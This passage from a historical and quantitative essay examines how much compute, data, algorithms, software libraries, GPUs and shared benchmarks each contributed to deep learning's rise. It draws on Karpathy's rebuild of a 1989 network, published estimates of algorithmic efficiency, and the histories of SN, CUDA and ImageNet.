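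The two best-known innovations are missing from the table because Krizhevsky and colleagues could not measure their effects in the same way. They tested ReLUs on a small four-layer network, which reached a given training error about six times sooner than the same network with tanh units. At that rate, tanh would have lengthened AlexNet's training from under a week to more than a month, so an algorithmic innovation substituted for a faster computer. But dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps. Without it the network memorised too many of its examples, as it also did without shifted and mirrored copies of the photographs, and the group would have had to use a smaller network.

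AlexNet's combination of ingredients worked, and rivals with the same photographs fell far behind. But the result doesn't show how well a support vector machine would have done with equally clever use of two GPUs, or how well AlexNet would have done with a tenth of the data.

*Building High Level Features*, another well-known experiment of 2012, enlarged the dataset, the network and the computer together, so their effects are even harder to separate. It used a large cluster to train a network on frames from YouTube videos, at 200 by 200 pixels when 32 by 32 was typical. The paper argued that researchers usually shrank their datasets and networks to finish training in a practical time, and that this prevented the networks from learning high-level features. If that is right, small experiments that change one ingredient at a time could miss an effect that appears only when all three grow together.

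### The network of 1989 on a modern laptop

In 2022, the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy ran the most direct test of an old network by rebuilding the digit recognizer that LeCun and colleagues had described in 1989. The original trained for three days on a Sun workstation, using 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels, and misclassified 102 of 2,007 test digits, or 5.0%. Karpathy's version trained in about 90 seconds on a laptop, roughly 3,000 times faster, and misclassified 82, or 4.1%.

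The match is only approximate. The original images seem to be lost, so Karpathy shrank digits from MNIST to the same size. He also had to guess some of the connections and the range of the starting weights. He used ordinary stochastic gradient descent instead of the original's more elaborate method. His network made fewer mistakes than the original on the test digits but more on the training digits (45 versus 10).

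Karpathy trained the rebuilt network for longer without changing anything else, and the results did not improve substantially. A modern GPU trained it more slowly than the laptop's processor did, because the network was tiny and processed one example at a time. Faster machines help a network of this kind only if someone uses them to train a bigger one, supply more data or try more ideas.

He then introduced modern methods one after another:

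| Version of the network | Mistakes on 2,007 test digits |
| --- | --- |
| rebuilt network of 1989 | 82 |
| with a modern measure of error | 87 |
| with an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight | 72 |
| with digits shifted by up to one pixel, and 60 passes instead of 23 | 43 |
| with dropout and ReLUs, and 80 passes | 32 |

Together these changes removed about 60% of the mistakes without making the network larger. More than half of the improvement came from the shifted digits, which changed the data as much as the method. Switching from tanh to ReLUs made little difference by itself, as expected in such a shallow network. Further changes, including a small transformer, brought no substantial improvement.

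Karpathy also trained on 50,000 digits instead of 7,291, with and without the modern methods, which gives four combinations.

| | 7,291 training digits | 50,000 training digits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Methods of 1989 | 82 mistakes | 54 mistakes |
| Modern methods | 32 mistakes | 24 mistakes |

The extra data removed 28 mistakes from the old network but only 8 from the modern one. Modern methods removed 50 mistakes with the small collection and 30 with the large one. Data therefore accounts for either about half of the total improvement or about a seventh, depending on which change is made first. Here the extra data and the modern methods partly substituted for each other, because shifted copies and dropout both make up for a shortage of examples.

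These counts are small and each comes from a single reported run, so the difference between 32 and 24 could be chance. The unexplained difference of 20 mistakes between the original and rebuilt networks is nearly as large as the effect of the extra data. But the ranking of the four combinations is plausible, and anyone can check it by repeating the experiment with the course notebooks from Chameleon's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"*.

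Both improvements would have required more training time in 1989. With 80 passes instead of 23, training would have taken ten days or more. The run on 50,000 digits with the old methods made 100 passes and presented digits to the network about 30 times as often as the original run, so it would have taken the Sun workstation three months. Karpathy did not report results for a larger network, but he thought that further gains would probably require one, and that a researcher sent back to 1989 would eventually have been stuck without a bigger computer.

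The experiment also overstates the role of methods, because Karpathy knew which ones to try. Researchers had found dropout and the new optimiser in the 2010s by running many experiments on fast machines. The result therefore shows that better methods would have helped in 1989, but not that anyone could have found them then.

### Changing only the data

It is hard to change only the data in an experiment, because more data usually means more computation too, unless the network trains on each example fewer times. The speech researchers came close to doing this with voice searches on mobile phones. A network trained on 24 hours of labelled recordings got 69.6% of the sentences right. Adding another 24 hours of labelled recordings raised this to 71.7%, while adding 24 hours of unlabelled recordings, used only for pretraining, raised it to 69.8%. This suggests that the network needed more labels,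 contrary to what Hinton had argued a few years before.

An older experiment had shown the value of more data without using deep networks. In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001), Michele Banko and Eric Brill trained simple programs to choose between words that people confuse, such as "then" and "than". Researchers had typically used up to a million words of text. Banko and Brill used up to a billion, and accuracy was still rising. Raina and colleagues cited this work in 2009 as evidence that simple models can beat complex ones just because they can learn from far more examples. They took it as a reason to make neural networks faster, since a method too slow to train on the extra data can't benefit from it.

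Chen Sun and colleagues (2017) repeated the exercise with photographs in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*. They trained networks of the same design on between 10 million and 300 million images that Google had labelled automatically, with about a fifth of the labels wrong. They then adapted the networks to other tasks, such as finding objects in a scene. Performance rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of images, so each tenfold increase gave a similar gain. On the standard object-finding test, the score rose from 34.3 with ordinary ImageNet pretraining to 37.4 with the larger collection.

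That is a modest improvement from about 250 times as many photographs. But the network already worked well without the extra photographs, and deeper networks gained more from them than a shallower one did.

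## Statistical estimates of how much each factor contributed

Karpathy's experiment covers one network and one task. To cover a whole field, researchers have collected many published systems and fitted a formula that predicts each one's performance from its compute, its data and its date. If two systems used the same compute and data but the later one did better, researchers count the difference as algorithmic progress.

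Algorithmic progress is usually measured by how much compute it saves, or the gain in algorithmic efficiency. Multiplying actual compute by this gain gives effective compute, the amount that the old methods would have needed for the same result.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares estimates of algorithmic progress to the Solow residual in economics, the part of a country's growth that extra workers and machines can't explain. Economists credit that part to technology without observing it directly. Estimates of algorithmic progress have the same weakness because they include any improvement over time that isn't in the figures for compute and data, such as cleaner data and more careful tuning.

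### Training newer networks to AlexNet's score

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) trained popular open-source vision networks on ImageNet and recorded how much compute each had used when it matched the top-5 accuracy of their version of AlexNet, 79.1%. This method did not require a fitted formula. The compute savings came partly from fewer passes through the images and partly from less compute per pass.

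| Network | Passes reduced by a factor of | Compute per pass reduced by a factor of | Total saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GoogLeNet, 2014 | 11 | 0.38 (an increase) | 4.3 |
| MobileNet, 2017 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v2, 2018 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0, 2019 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

A 44-fold saving in seven years means the compute required halved every 16 months. Over the same period, Moore's law, the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, would have made hardware 11 times more efficient.

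The factor of 44 depends on small choices. AlexNet reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes. If its designers had stopped there, the saving would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also changed how the step size shrank during training, which often raised a network's measured efficiency two- to fourfold but hardly affected its final accuracy.

"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" attributes the gains to batch normalisation, residual connections, sparser connections, automated searches for good designs and a better choice of network size. It reports too few ablations to estimate how much each contributed. In a few attempts to train a ShuffleNet without batch normalisation, the network didn't learn, and the paper suggests that it may have needed carefully chosen starting weights.

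The choice of target score matters even more. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimated how quickly the compute needed for different levels of top-1 accuracy had fallen. The compute needed halved every 7.7 months for 60% accuracy and every 0.67 months for 88%. An old network can reach an easy target with a bit more compute, but it may never reach a hard one with any amount, and then the saving in compute has no upper limit.

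### Fitting a formula to vision networks

Erdil and Besiroglu preferred to use the results that researchers had reported for their own networks. They extended an existing collection of 124 vision models and fitted this formula, in which s is the sigmoid:

top-1 accuracy = s(C) × s(D)

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × years since 2012 + 0.154 × ln(compute ÷ AlexNet's compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × years since 2012 + 0.063 × ln(training images ÷ AlexNet's training images)

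For AlexNet, the last two terms of each sum are zero, so the formula predicts s(0.889) × s(1.783), or 61%. The true figure was about 63%. A year of progress adds 0.159 to C and a doubling of compute adds 0.107 (0.154 × ln 2), so a year has about the same effect as one and a half doublings. After allowing for uncertainty, Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that algorithmic progress halves the compute requirement about every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 25 months.

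If seven years pass and compute grows 1,000-fold while the number of images stays the same, the formula predicts that accuracy rises from 61% to 83%. How much of that rise is credited to compute, and how much to the passage of time, depends on which is counted first.

| | Compute added first | Algorithms added first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain from compute | 14.3 points | 6.5 points |
| Gain from algorithms | 8.3 points | 16.1 points |

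Compute gets 63% of the credit if it is counted first and 29% if it is counted second, because accuracy can't exceed 100% and each further improvement adds less. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages a factor's contribution over all possible orders. In this example, compute's share is 46%.

Their results for real pairs of networks vary widely.

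| Comparison | Algorithms | Compute | Number of images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | none |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

ResNet-50 is an early residual network, and ResNeXt-101 is a later variant. BiT-L and ViT-e are larger networks that also trained on far more images. Algorithms mattered more than compute and data in the early years, but less later.

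The shares measure only what changed between two networks. AlexNet and ResNet-50 were trained on the same ImageNet photographs, so data's share in the first row is zero, even though neither network would have worked without them. This limits what we can learn from the shares about 2012, when ImageNet was itself one of the changes.

### The same method applied to language

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (*Algorithmic progress in language models*, 2024) applied the method to 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. They measured how well each model predicted text from Wikipedia and from the Penn Treebank, an older collection of mostly newspaper text. After comparing about 90 versions of the formula, they estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

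At roughly that pace, methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2014 and 2023, while the compute used in training grew about a million-fold. Together, these gains increased effective compute 22-billion-fold, and actual compute accounts for 58% of that increase on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues instead used the Shapley value to divide the improvement in performance, and attributed between 60% and 95% of it to compute.

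Ho and colleagues give "compute" a broader meaning than it has in the vision study. They count both larger networks and more text as growth in compute, because both make training longer. In the step from a simple recurrent network of 2012 to an LSTM of 2016, larger networks contributed 13%, more text 46% and algorithms 41%. If data is counted separately, it is the largest factor in that period.

Nobody has directly observed a 22,000-fold saving. Ho and colleagues warn that their collection contains no gain as large as 10,000-fold, and that newer methods may bring little or no benefit to much smaller models.

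Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes a more basic objection from Parker Whitfill, which is that the formula assumes all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date. If researchers publish small models only when the methods are unusually good, but publish large ones regardless, small models look better than they typically are. The formula then underestimates the benefit of compute and overestimates how much compute a year of progress is worth. If the laboratories with the most compute also have the best methods, the error goes the other way. Whitfill's correction could reduce the estimated growth rate by a factor of up to nine.

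### Faster estimates and a puzzle

More recent estimates are higher but no more certain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts scores from many tests on a common scale. According to Epoch AI, the paper's main method puts efficiency growth at sixfold a year, with a range from twofold to 50-fold across families of models. Two other methods give 20-fold and 10-fold, and the individual estimates behind the 10-fold figure range from twofold to 400-fold.

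One problem is that a few pairs of models can produce absurd rates of compute savings. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold saving every month would compound to about 244 million-fold (5¹²) in a year.

Similar estimates can also mislead when they measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three that imply halving times of six to eight months, but notes that two concern the cost of training and the third the cost of running a finished model.

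Epoch AI's own best guess is that efficiency grows tenfold per year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. Over the almost six years between GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, that rate implies a million-fold gain, which Epoch AI finds hard to reconcile with the two models' fairly similar designs. Two plausible explanations are that a few changes brought larger gains as models grew, and that much of the supposed algorithmic progress was better data.

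### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025) tried to reconstruct the 22,000-fold gain from experiments. They took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one ingredient at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same score. Reverting to an older way of rescaling the signals between layers made the largest difference, increasing the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. The factor was 1.67 for the optimiser, 1.44 for the method of marking word order and 1.17 for the activation function.

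The separate gains, including the step from LSTMs to transformers, multiply to a factor of 21.7. When Gundlach and colleagues compared the complete modern transformer with an LSTM, the gain was only a factor of 7.9. They explain the difference with the analogy of testing a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would perform worse there than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved. The same problem affects any ablation that removes one ingredient from a finished system, including those on AlexNet.

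Adding published estimates for other innovations raised the total to about 76-fold, far short of 22,000-fold. Most of the remaining gain could come from changes that matter more at larger scale. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size and measured the reducible loss, the part of the prediction error that a better model could remove. With ten times as much compute, the reducible loss fell by about 14% for LSTMs and 19% for transformers. An LSTM therefore needs about 24 times as much compute to match the improvement a transformer gets from ten times as much, so the transformer's advantage grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in its compute.

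Laboratories also changed how they divided compute between model size and training text, and this change became more valuable with scale. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. For 100 times as much compute, their rule gives a model about 29 times as large and 3.5 times as much text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and text should grow about equally, which means about tenfold each for the same increase in compute.

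Extrapolated to the scale of 2023, all the changes together multiply to a factor of 3,360. The move from LSTMs to early transformers contributes a factor of 352, and the new balance between model size and amount of training text contributes a factor of 3.7. The effects of these two changes depend on scale, and together they account for 88% of the logarithm of the total.

The estimate for 2023 is a long extrapolation, since it applies to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, over 100,000 times the roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP used by the largest LSTM. If the difference in how fast the two designs improve were 25% smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. The evidence that transformers gain more from scale is fairly good within the range tested, but the factor of 3,360 is a rough guess. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats the usual formula, which multiplies algorithmic quality by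 compute, as conclusively refuted, but an experiment on such small models can't support so strong a conclusion.

### Dividing credit when factors interact

If a method's value depends on scale, its share of the credit may be undefined even when everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose compute grows 1,000-fold, and a new method gives no gain at the old scale but a tenfold gain at the new one. Together they increase effective compute 10,000-fold, but the method's share of that increase depends on whether it is counted before or after the growth in compute.

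| Order | Compute's share | Method's share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute first, then the method | 75% | 25% |
| Method first, then compute | 100% | 0% |

The estimated contribution of each factor depends on which comes first. If compute comes first, it accounts for a 1,000-fold gain and the method for a further tenfold. If the method comes first, it adds nothing, and the growth in compute then appears to account for the full 10,000-fold gain.

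In Erdil and Besiroglu's vision example, the order mattered because accuracy has a ceiling. Measuring effective compute instead of accuracy removes that problem, since in their formula a year of progress multiplies effective compute by the same factor at every scale. That change doesn't help here, because the extra factor of ten requires both the method and the scale. The Shapley value would give the method 12.5% by averaging over the two orders, but this average is a convention and doesn't describe what would have happened without the method or without the compute.

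The rate of progress also depends on which old method is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that use mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each word. The series becomes about 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, but it is always about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so by that baseline there is no progress. The example includes no inventions after the first model, so the growing advantage over LSTMs comes entirely from the growth in compute.

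### Better data counted as better algorithms

Epoch AI's other explanation is that the progress not due to compute comes largely from better data. The forum post *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* presents Beren Millidge's argument that this makes the label "algorithmic progress" misleading. Laboratories used to train models on barely filtered web pages, but they now filter heavily and add text written by other models. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with about 3% of the training compute, though most of that saving disappears if the teacher's training is included.

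Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured the effects of better training text and better model recipes separately. They took a published model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on the combinations, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They compared the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice, because text-prediction errors can't be compared fairly between models trained on different collections. At the largest scale, the improvement in text was equivalent to using 12.0 times as much compute, and the improvement in recipes was equivalent to using 3.7 times as much.

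They conclude that the two kinds of gain are mostly independent, since adding a recipe effect to a text effect explained 88% of the variation in scores. But the separate savings in compute, 12.0-fold and 3.7-fold, can't simply be multiplied. Their product is 44, whereas changing both recipe and text gave a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. As in the work of Gundlach and colleagues, gains measured one at a time exaggerate the combined effect.

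The result may not hold for large models. A small model has little capacity to waste on bad text, so filtering helps it more. Patel and Han also think the newer recipes were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, by preventing breakdowns that don't occur in small ones. Their ranking of the collections also depends on the tests. The Pile, a varied collection that includes computer code and patents, did worse than the web pages used for GPT-2, probably because the tests covered ordinary English prose.

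### How soon breakthroughs followed algorithms and datasets

An earlier argument for the importance of data relied only on dates. *Datasets Over Algorithms*, by Alexander Wissner-Gross and published by Edge, compares the ages of the algorithm and the dataset behind each of six well-known AI successes.

| Breakthrough | Age of the algorithm | Age of the dataset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speech recognition, 1994 | 10 years | 3 years |
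| Deep Blue at chess, 1997 | 14 years | 6 years |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | 17 years | under 1 year |
| IBM's Watson at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | 20 years | 1 year |
| GoogLeNet at recognising objects, 2014 | 25 years | 4 years |
| DeepMind's program for Atari games, 2015 | 23 years | 2 years |

The algorithms were about 18 years old on average, and the datasets were less than three years old. Wissner-Gross therefore suggests that the missing factor was the datasets.

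However, he dated the algorithms and the datasets differently. In five of the six cases, he described the algorithm as a "variant" of an older one but used the original's date. He dated Watson's documents by their latest update, one year before the success, although Wikipedia, one of the sources, had existed for ten years. If the algorithms are also dated by the version used, GoogLeNet's design was new in 2014 and DeepMind's version of Q-learning was two years old, so neither is older than its dataset.

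Wissner-Gross also picked famous successes, so the list can't show how often a new dataset led to nothing. Other successes don't fit the pattern. Hernandez and Brown report that in 2017 the newly introduced transformer matched an earlier network's results on a 2014 translation test with 61 times less compute. When Cireşan and colleagues set their record on handwritten digits in 2010, backpropagation had been well known for 24 years and the MNIST collection was 12 years old. The new elements were the use of a GPU and deformed copies of the old digits.

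The comparison leaves out computer speed. Deep Blue was thousands of times faster than a typical AI program of its day, so its speed explains its victory at least as well as its collection of grandmaster games does.

### Why estimates that begin in 2012 say little about 2012

Most of these estimates start with AlexNet or later. Hernandez and Brown measure how much the compute needed to match AlexNet fell, so their estimate leaves out any compute that AlexNet itself saved over older methods. They believe that this saving was large, and that the first system to achieve something new may be a gain in efficiency of 100-fold or more. The language study begins in 2012, but it has few models from before 2017, and the earliest one with a known amount of training compute dates from 2014.

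Compute also grew for different reasons before and after the turning point. *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2021) estimates that computers became about 10 million times faster between Rosenblatt's work in 1958 and the revival of neural networks in the late 2000s. Nearly all of that improvement happened regardless of how well neural networks worked. NASNet-A, a 2018 vision network, made half as many errors as AlexNet but used more than 1,000 times as much compute. Better hardware accounts for only a factor of six in that increase. The rest came from using more processors or running them for longer, which laboratories could afford because earlier networks had succeeded. The share that these studies attribute to compute after 2012 is therefore partly a result of that success.

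Other fields have a more direct way to compare periods. Ho and colleagues describe a test in which researchers ran 2019 programs for solving logic puzzles on 1999 computers, and programs from the early 2000s on 2019 computers. Both combinations solved about the same number of puzzles, so software and hardware had contributed about equally to the progress. Karpathy's rebuilt digit network is the closest equivalent for neural networks, but he ran the modern methods on a modern laptop and only estimated how they would have performed in 1989.

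The work of Gundlach and colleagues allows a rough guess about the 1990s. They estimate that a decade of new language-model methods gives perhaps a 20-fold gain in total at 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than the 32-fold gain in hardware that Moore's law gives over ten years. An AI program with 500 MIPS in 1998 would have needed nearly eight months for that much computation. Anyone who had invented the transformer then would have seen only a small part of the advantage it has today, and might well have dropped it. But the comparison starts from an LSTM with modern starting weights and a modern optimiser, so it leaves out the gains from the fixes that made deep networks trainable.

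## Software, hardware and shared benchmarks in the historical record

The formulas in those statistical studies have no term for software. If a library lets a student test an idea in an afternoon rather than a month, the benefit appears as algorithmic progress or not at all, so the evidence about software has to be historical.

In *Nature of progress in Deep Learning*, a post he wrote soon after rebuilding the 1989 digit network, Karpathy argues that computing infrastructure and software limited progress for decades. He gives most of the credit for AlexNet to thousands of engineers who made chips faster and hard drives bigger, built Google's image search and Amazon Mechanical Turk, and developed GPUs and CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming them. He describes the work of Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton as the "final assembly".

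Most items on that list are hardware or sources of data. CUDA is the only one that neural network programmers used as a programming tool, so the list supports his claim about infrastructure better than his claim about software. A program from the 1980s can help test the claim about software.

### What the SN simulator could do in 1988

Léon Bottou and Yann LeCun began SN in 1987 as a neural network simulator for the Amiga home computer, according to the project history of Lush, the name SN later took. In *SN*, Bottou and Le Cun (1988) describe a version that also ran on workstations and Cray supercomputers. They wrote the heavy calculations in C, a fast language, and added a small Lisp interpreter so that users could describe a network and direct its training with short commands. One command built a network of 400 inputs, 50 hidden units and 76 outputs and connected every layer fully to the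 next. In their test, SN ran slightly faster than a backpropagation simulator written in Pascal, so the interpreter did not slow it much.

Canziani and Bottou (2024), in *SN code*, showed that the program still runs by training the article's example network on a current Mac. Without its comments and display commands, the script is about a dozen lines long. Its training loop has the same steps as one written today in PyTorch, a popular deep learning library. They call SN the grandfather of PyTorch, by way of the Torch library.

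SN also came with a good way to choose starting weights. It drew each weight from between −2.38/√n and 2.38/√n, where n is the number of inputs to the unit. This gives a variance of about 1.9/n, nearly six times that of the method Glorot and Bengio found was still usual in 2010. The variance is somewhat larger than the 1/n rule requires, but the flat ends of the tanh curve stop the signal from growing without limit. SN therefore avoided, in 1988, the shrinking signals that held back deep networks twenty years later. In a speech recognition paper that year, Bottou also explained how to set the starting weights, but he wrote it in French for a conference in Nîmes.

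*Reconnaissance de la parole par réseaux connexionnistes* (Bottou, 1988) shows how far a good program could make up for a slow computer. Bottou trained his speech network on ordinary workstations, while another group needed a supercomputer to distinguish just three consonants. He attributes the difference to his use of stochastic gradient descent; the other group went through all its examples before each change to the weights.

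SN had competitors. *GRADSIM* (Watrous, 1988) describes a simulator from the University of Pennsylvania, and an old software archive at FUNET, the Finnish university network, lists others from Rochester and Stuttgart. Karpathy's claim is therefore wrong if it means that researchers around 1990 had no convenient way to describe and train a network.

Neural network researchers lacked a shared program that anyone could use and improve. Bottou and his friends sold SN through their company, Neuristique, while Bell Labs developed its own version and used it to build LeCun's convolutional networks and the cheque reader. AT&T didn't release its code for free use until 2001, and Bottou and LeCun then merged the incompatible versions into Lush. Bottou writes in *Neuristique s.a* that Lush later became less relevant because it didn't support GPUs. Its way of describing networks was still good, but GPUs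 had become the fastest affordable hardware.

### Automatic differentiation

SN could find the gradient for any arrangement of its built-in units and connections, but someone who invented a new operation had to work out its derivative and program it in C. Automatic differentiation removes that work by recording every elementary operation the program performs and using a stored rule for the derivative of each.

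Take the function y = (w × x)², which has two operations, with w = 3 and x = 2.

1. The program multiplies w by x, gets 6 and stores it as a.
2. It squares a and gets y = 36.
3. Working backward, it applies the rule for squaring, so y changes with a at a rate of 2a = 12.
4. It applies the rule for multiplication, so a changes with w at a rate of x = 2. Multiplying the two rates gives 24, the rate at which y changes with w.

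Raising w to 3.01 confirms this, because y rises to 36.24, an increase of 24 × 0.01. To replace the square with a cube, a researcher only has to change one symbol, without deriving anything by hand. The program uses the rule for cubing in step 3 and gets 3a² = 108, so the rate for w becomes 216.

In a network with hundreds of operations, automatic differentiation saves days of algebra and prevents mistakes that are hard to notice. A program with a wrong sign in a hand-written derivative usually doesn't crash, but the network learns badly, and the programmer may conclude that the idea was bad. Estimating the gradient without derivatives, by changing each weight slightly and running the network again, would take about 60 million runs per gradient for AlexNet instead of one backward pass.

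Baydin and Pearlmutter (2014), in *Automatic Differentiation of Algorithms for Machine Learning*, point out that the reverse mode of automatic differentiation came before backpropagation and includes it as a special case, yet people in machine learning made little use of the available tools. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (2015) describes general-purpose automatic differentiation as missing from the field's toolbox until very recently. Theano, which *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning* dates to 2010, was an early exception, because it was built for deep learning and derived gradients automatically. AlexNet didn't depend on automatic differentiation, but the technique made unusual designs easy to try from the mid-2010s, which helps explain why progress continued after 2012.

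### Graphics processors as a platform

Before Nvidia released CUDA in 2007, programmers who wanted to run a neural network on a GPU had to write the calculation as graphics operations. They stored numbers as the colours of pixels and had the chip multiply them as if it were shading a picture. CUDA let them write in a version of C, but they still had to divide the work among thousands of small tasks and decide which numbers to keep in which memory. The pseudonymous writer gwern, in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, remembers GPUs as a nightmare to program.

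Skill at this kind of programming was rare. *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) quotes a computer vision researcher who said AlexNet wouldn't have worked without the "totally incredible geek knowledge" Krizhevsky used to make two GPUs work together. Krizhevsky released his program, cuda-convnet, so others could reuse its routines. The table compares cuda-convnet with SN and PyTorch.

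| Task | SN, 1989 | cuda-convnet, 2012 | PyTorch, now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Describe a network of standard layers | a few Lisp commands | a text file | a few lines of Python |
| Find the gradients of standard layers | built in | built in | automatic |
| Add a new operation | write it and its derivative in C | write it and its derivative for the GPU | combine existing operations |
| Use a GPU | not available | built in, after Krizhevsky wrote the routines | built in |

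For an ordinary network, the user's work changed little between 1989 and 2012. The main change was that the same short description could control a much faster machine.

Caffe, another library for fast networks, appeared in the early 2010s, Google released TensorFlow in 2015, and PyTorch followed in 2016. *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning* reports that researchers posted over 32 times as many machine learning preprints in 2018 as in 2009, and partly credits these free libraries. But the successes of 2012 also attracted people and money, so we can't tell from the growth in papers how much the libraries contributed. CUDA and the GPU programs that a few people wrote for themselves mattered far more to the initial breakthrough than the famous libraries did.

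### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues more broadly that an idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks are her main example of a good idea that lost this lottery for decades. An ordinary processor is good at running varied instructions one after another, but it fetches numbers from memory through a narrow channel. Neural networks mostly multiply large tables of numbers, which keeps that channel busy and leaves the processor waiting.

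Companies and universities built special chips in the 1980s and 1990s, but too few people bought them. Hooker says a new chip now typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two or three years to develop. General-purpose chips also kept improving. If their speed doubled every two years, a special chip with a tenfold advantage would lose it in under seven years. GPUs avoided this problem because computer game players paid for their development.

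Her account of the GPU is convincing, but the rest has weaknesses. She writes that most of the necessary algorithms had been around for decades, but this leaves out how badly people chose starting weights and how much AlexNet gained from dropout. Her list of machines designed for logic programming includes the Connection Machine, although Danny Hillis had neural networks in mind when he founded the company that built it. She also says that no language clearly suited neural networks before Matlab in 1992, and that better software appeared only with Lush and Torch in the 2000s. But SN already supported neural networks in 1988 using Lisp, which she considers cumbersome for that purpose.

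Google's DistBelief raises a different doubt, about whether the field needed GPUs. This software spread the training of one network over many ordinary computers, and in 2012 Google used it with 16,000 processor cores to train a network on YouTube frames. If each core managed a billion FLOP per second, the cluster could have done AlexNet's roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP of training in about seven hours at full speed, or three days if it spent 90% of the time waiting for data. A few rich companies could probably have trained such a network without GPUs, but GPUs made the work possible for a professor and two students. Hooker notes that another team repeated the YouTube experiment a year later with four GPUs and two processor cores.

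Luck also mattered less before and after the GPU period than the word "lottery" suggests. Haigh's history in Communications of the ACM mentions that Bell Labs worked on its own neural network chips, and *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning* describes how Google later designed chips for deep learning. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) notes more generally that researchers can direct hardware design as well as be directed by it. Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

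### Shared benchmarks

A network that works also has to convince people, and machine learning researchers settle such questions in an unusual way, by comparing methods on shared benchmarks. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a benchmark consists of a task, a fixed dataset split into training and test examples, a score and a public ranking. Every method is trained and tested on the same examples, so a method can rank first even if nobody likes or understands it.

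*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces how the field adopted this system, drawing on 45 interviews, archives and an analysis of 90,000 papers from 14 conferences. In 1985, when the US military research agency DARPA had little money for speech recognition, its programme manager Allen Sears proposed a competition on recordings that the entrants had not heard. In the first contest, in 1987, a statistical system based on a hidden Markov model narrowly beat the only other entrant, a system of hand-written rules. Five more teams joined the next year, and the statistical method, which linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering", won easily.

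ImageNet did something similar for neural networks. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson says that without such benchmarks the field might have taken many more years to accept deep learning, and perhaps wouldn't have accepted it even now. AlexNet's lead of more than ten percentage points helped, since chance differences between training runs can be larger than the improvements people report on benchmarks, according to *Position* (2026). But Wilson probably overstates the role of benchmarks, because Google had put a neural network for speech on Android phones by 2012, so companies had a reason to switch to neural networks regardless of ImageNet.

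Benchmarks may also have delayed the shift to neural networks. Machine learning researchers had many by the 1990s, including the MNIST digits and a public collection that, as *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes, David Aha started as a graduate student at Irvine. Most had few training examples by later standards. Support vector machines do well on small datasets, so fair comparisons favoured them for years. A benchmark can show which method works best with the available data and computers, but not which would improve most with more of both.

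Koch and Peterson conclude that deep learning took over because it benefited from large datasets and faster computers, and "not because of any major intellectual advancement". They have good evidence for the timing. They searched papers from 14 conferences for terms belonging to five approaches, and found that publications on neural networks rose sharply in 2013 while the other approaches stagnated. But better machines, better methods or both could have produced the same sudden rise. The exact year also depends partly on the choice of conferences. None of them specialises in speech, where neural networks had begun to outperform other methods several years earlier.

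### Neglect or poor results?

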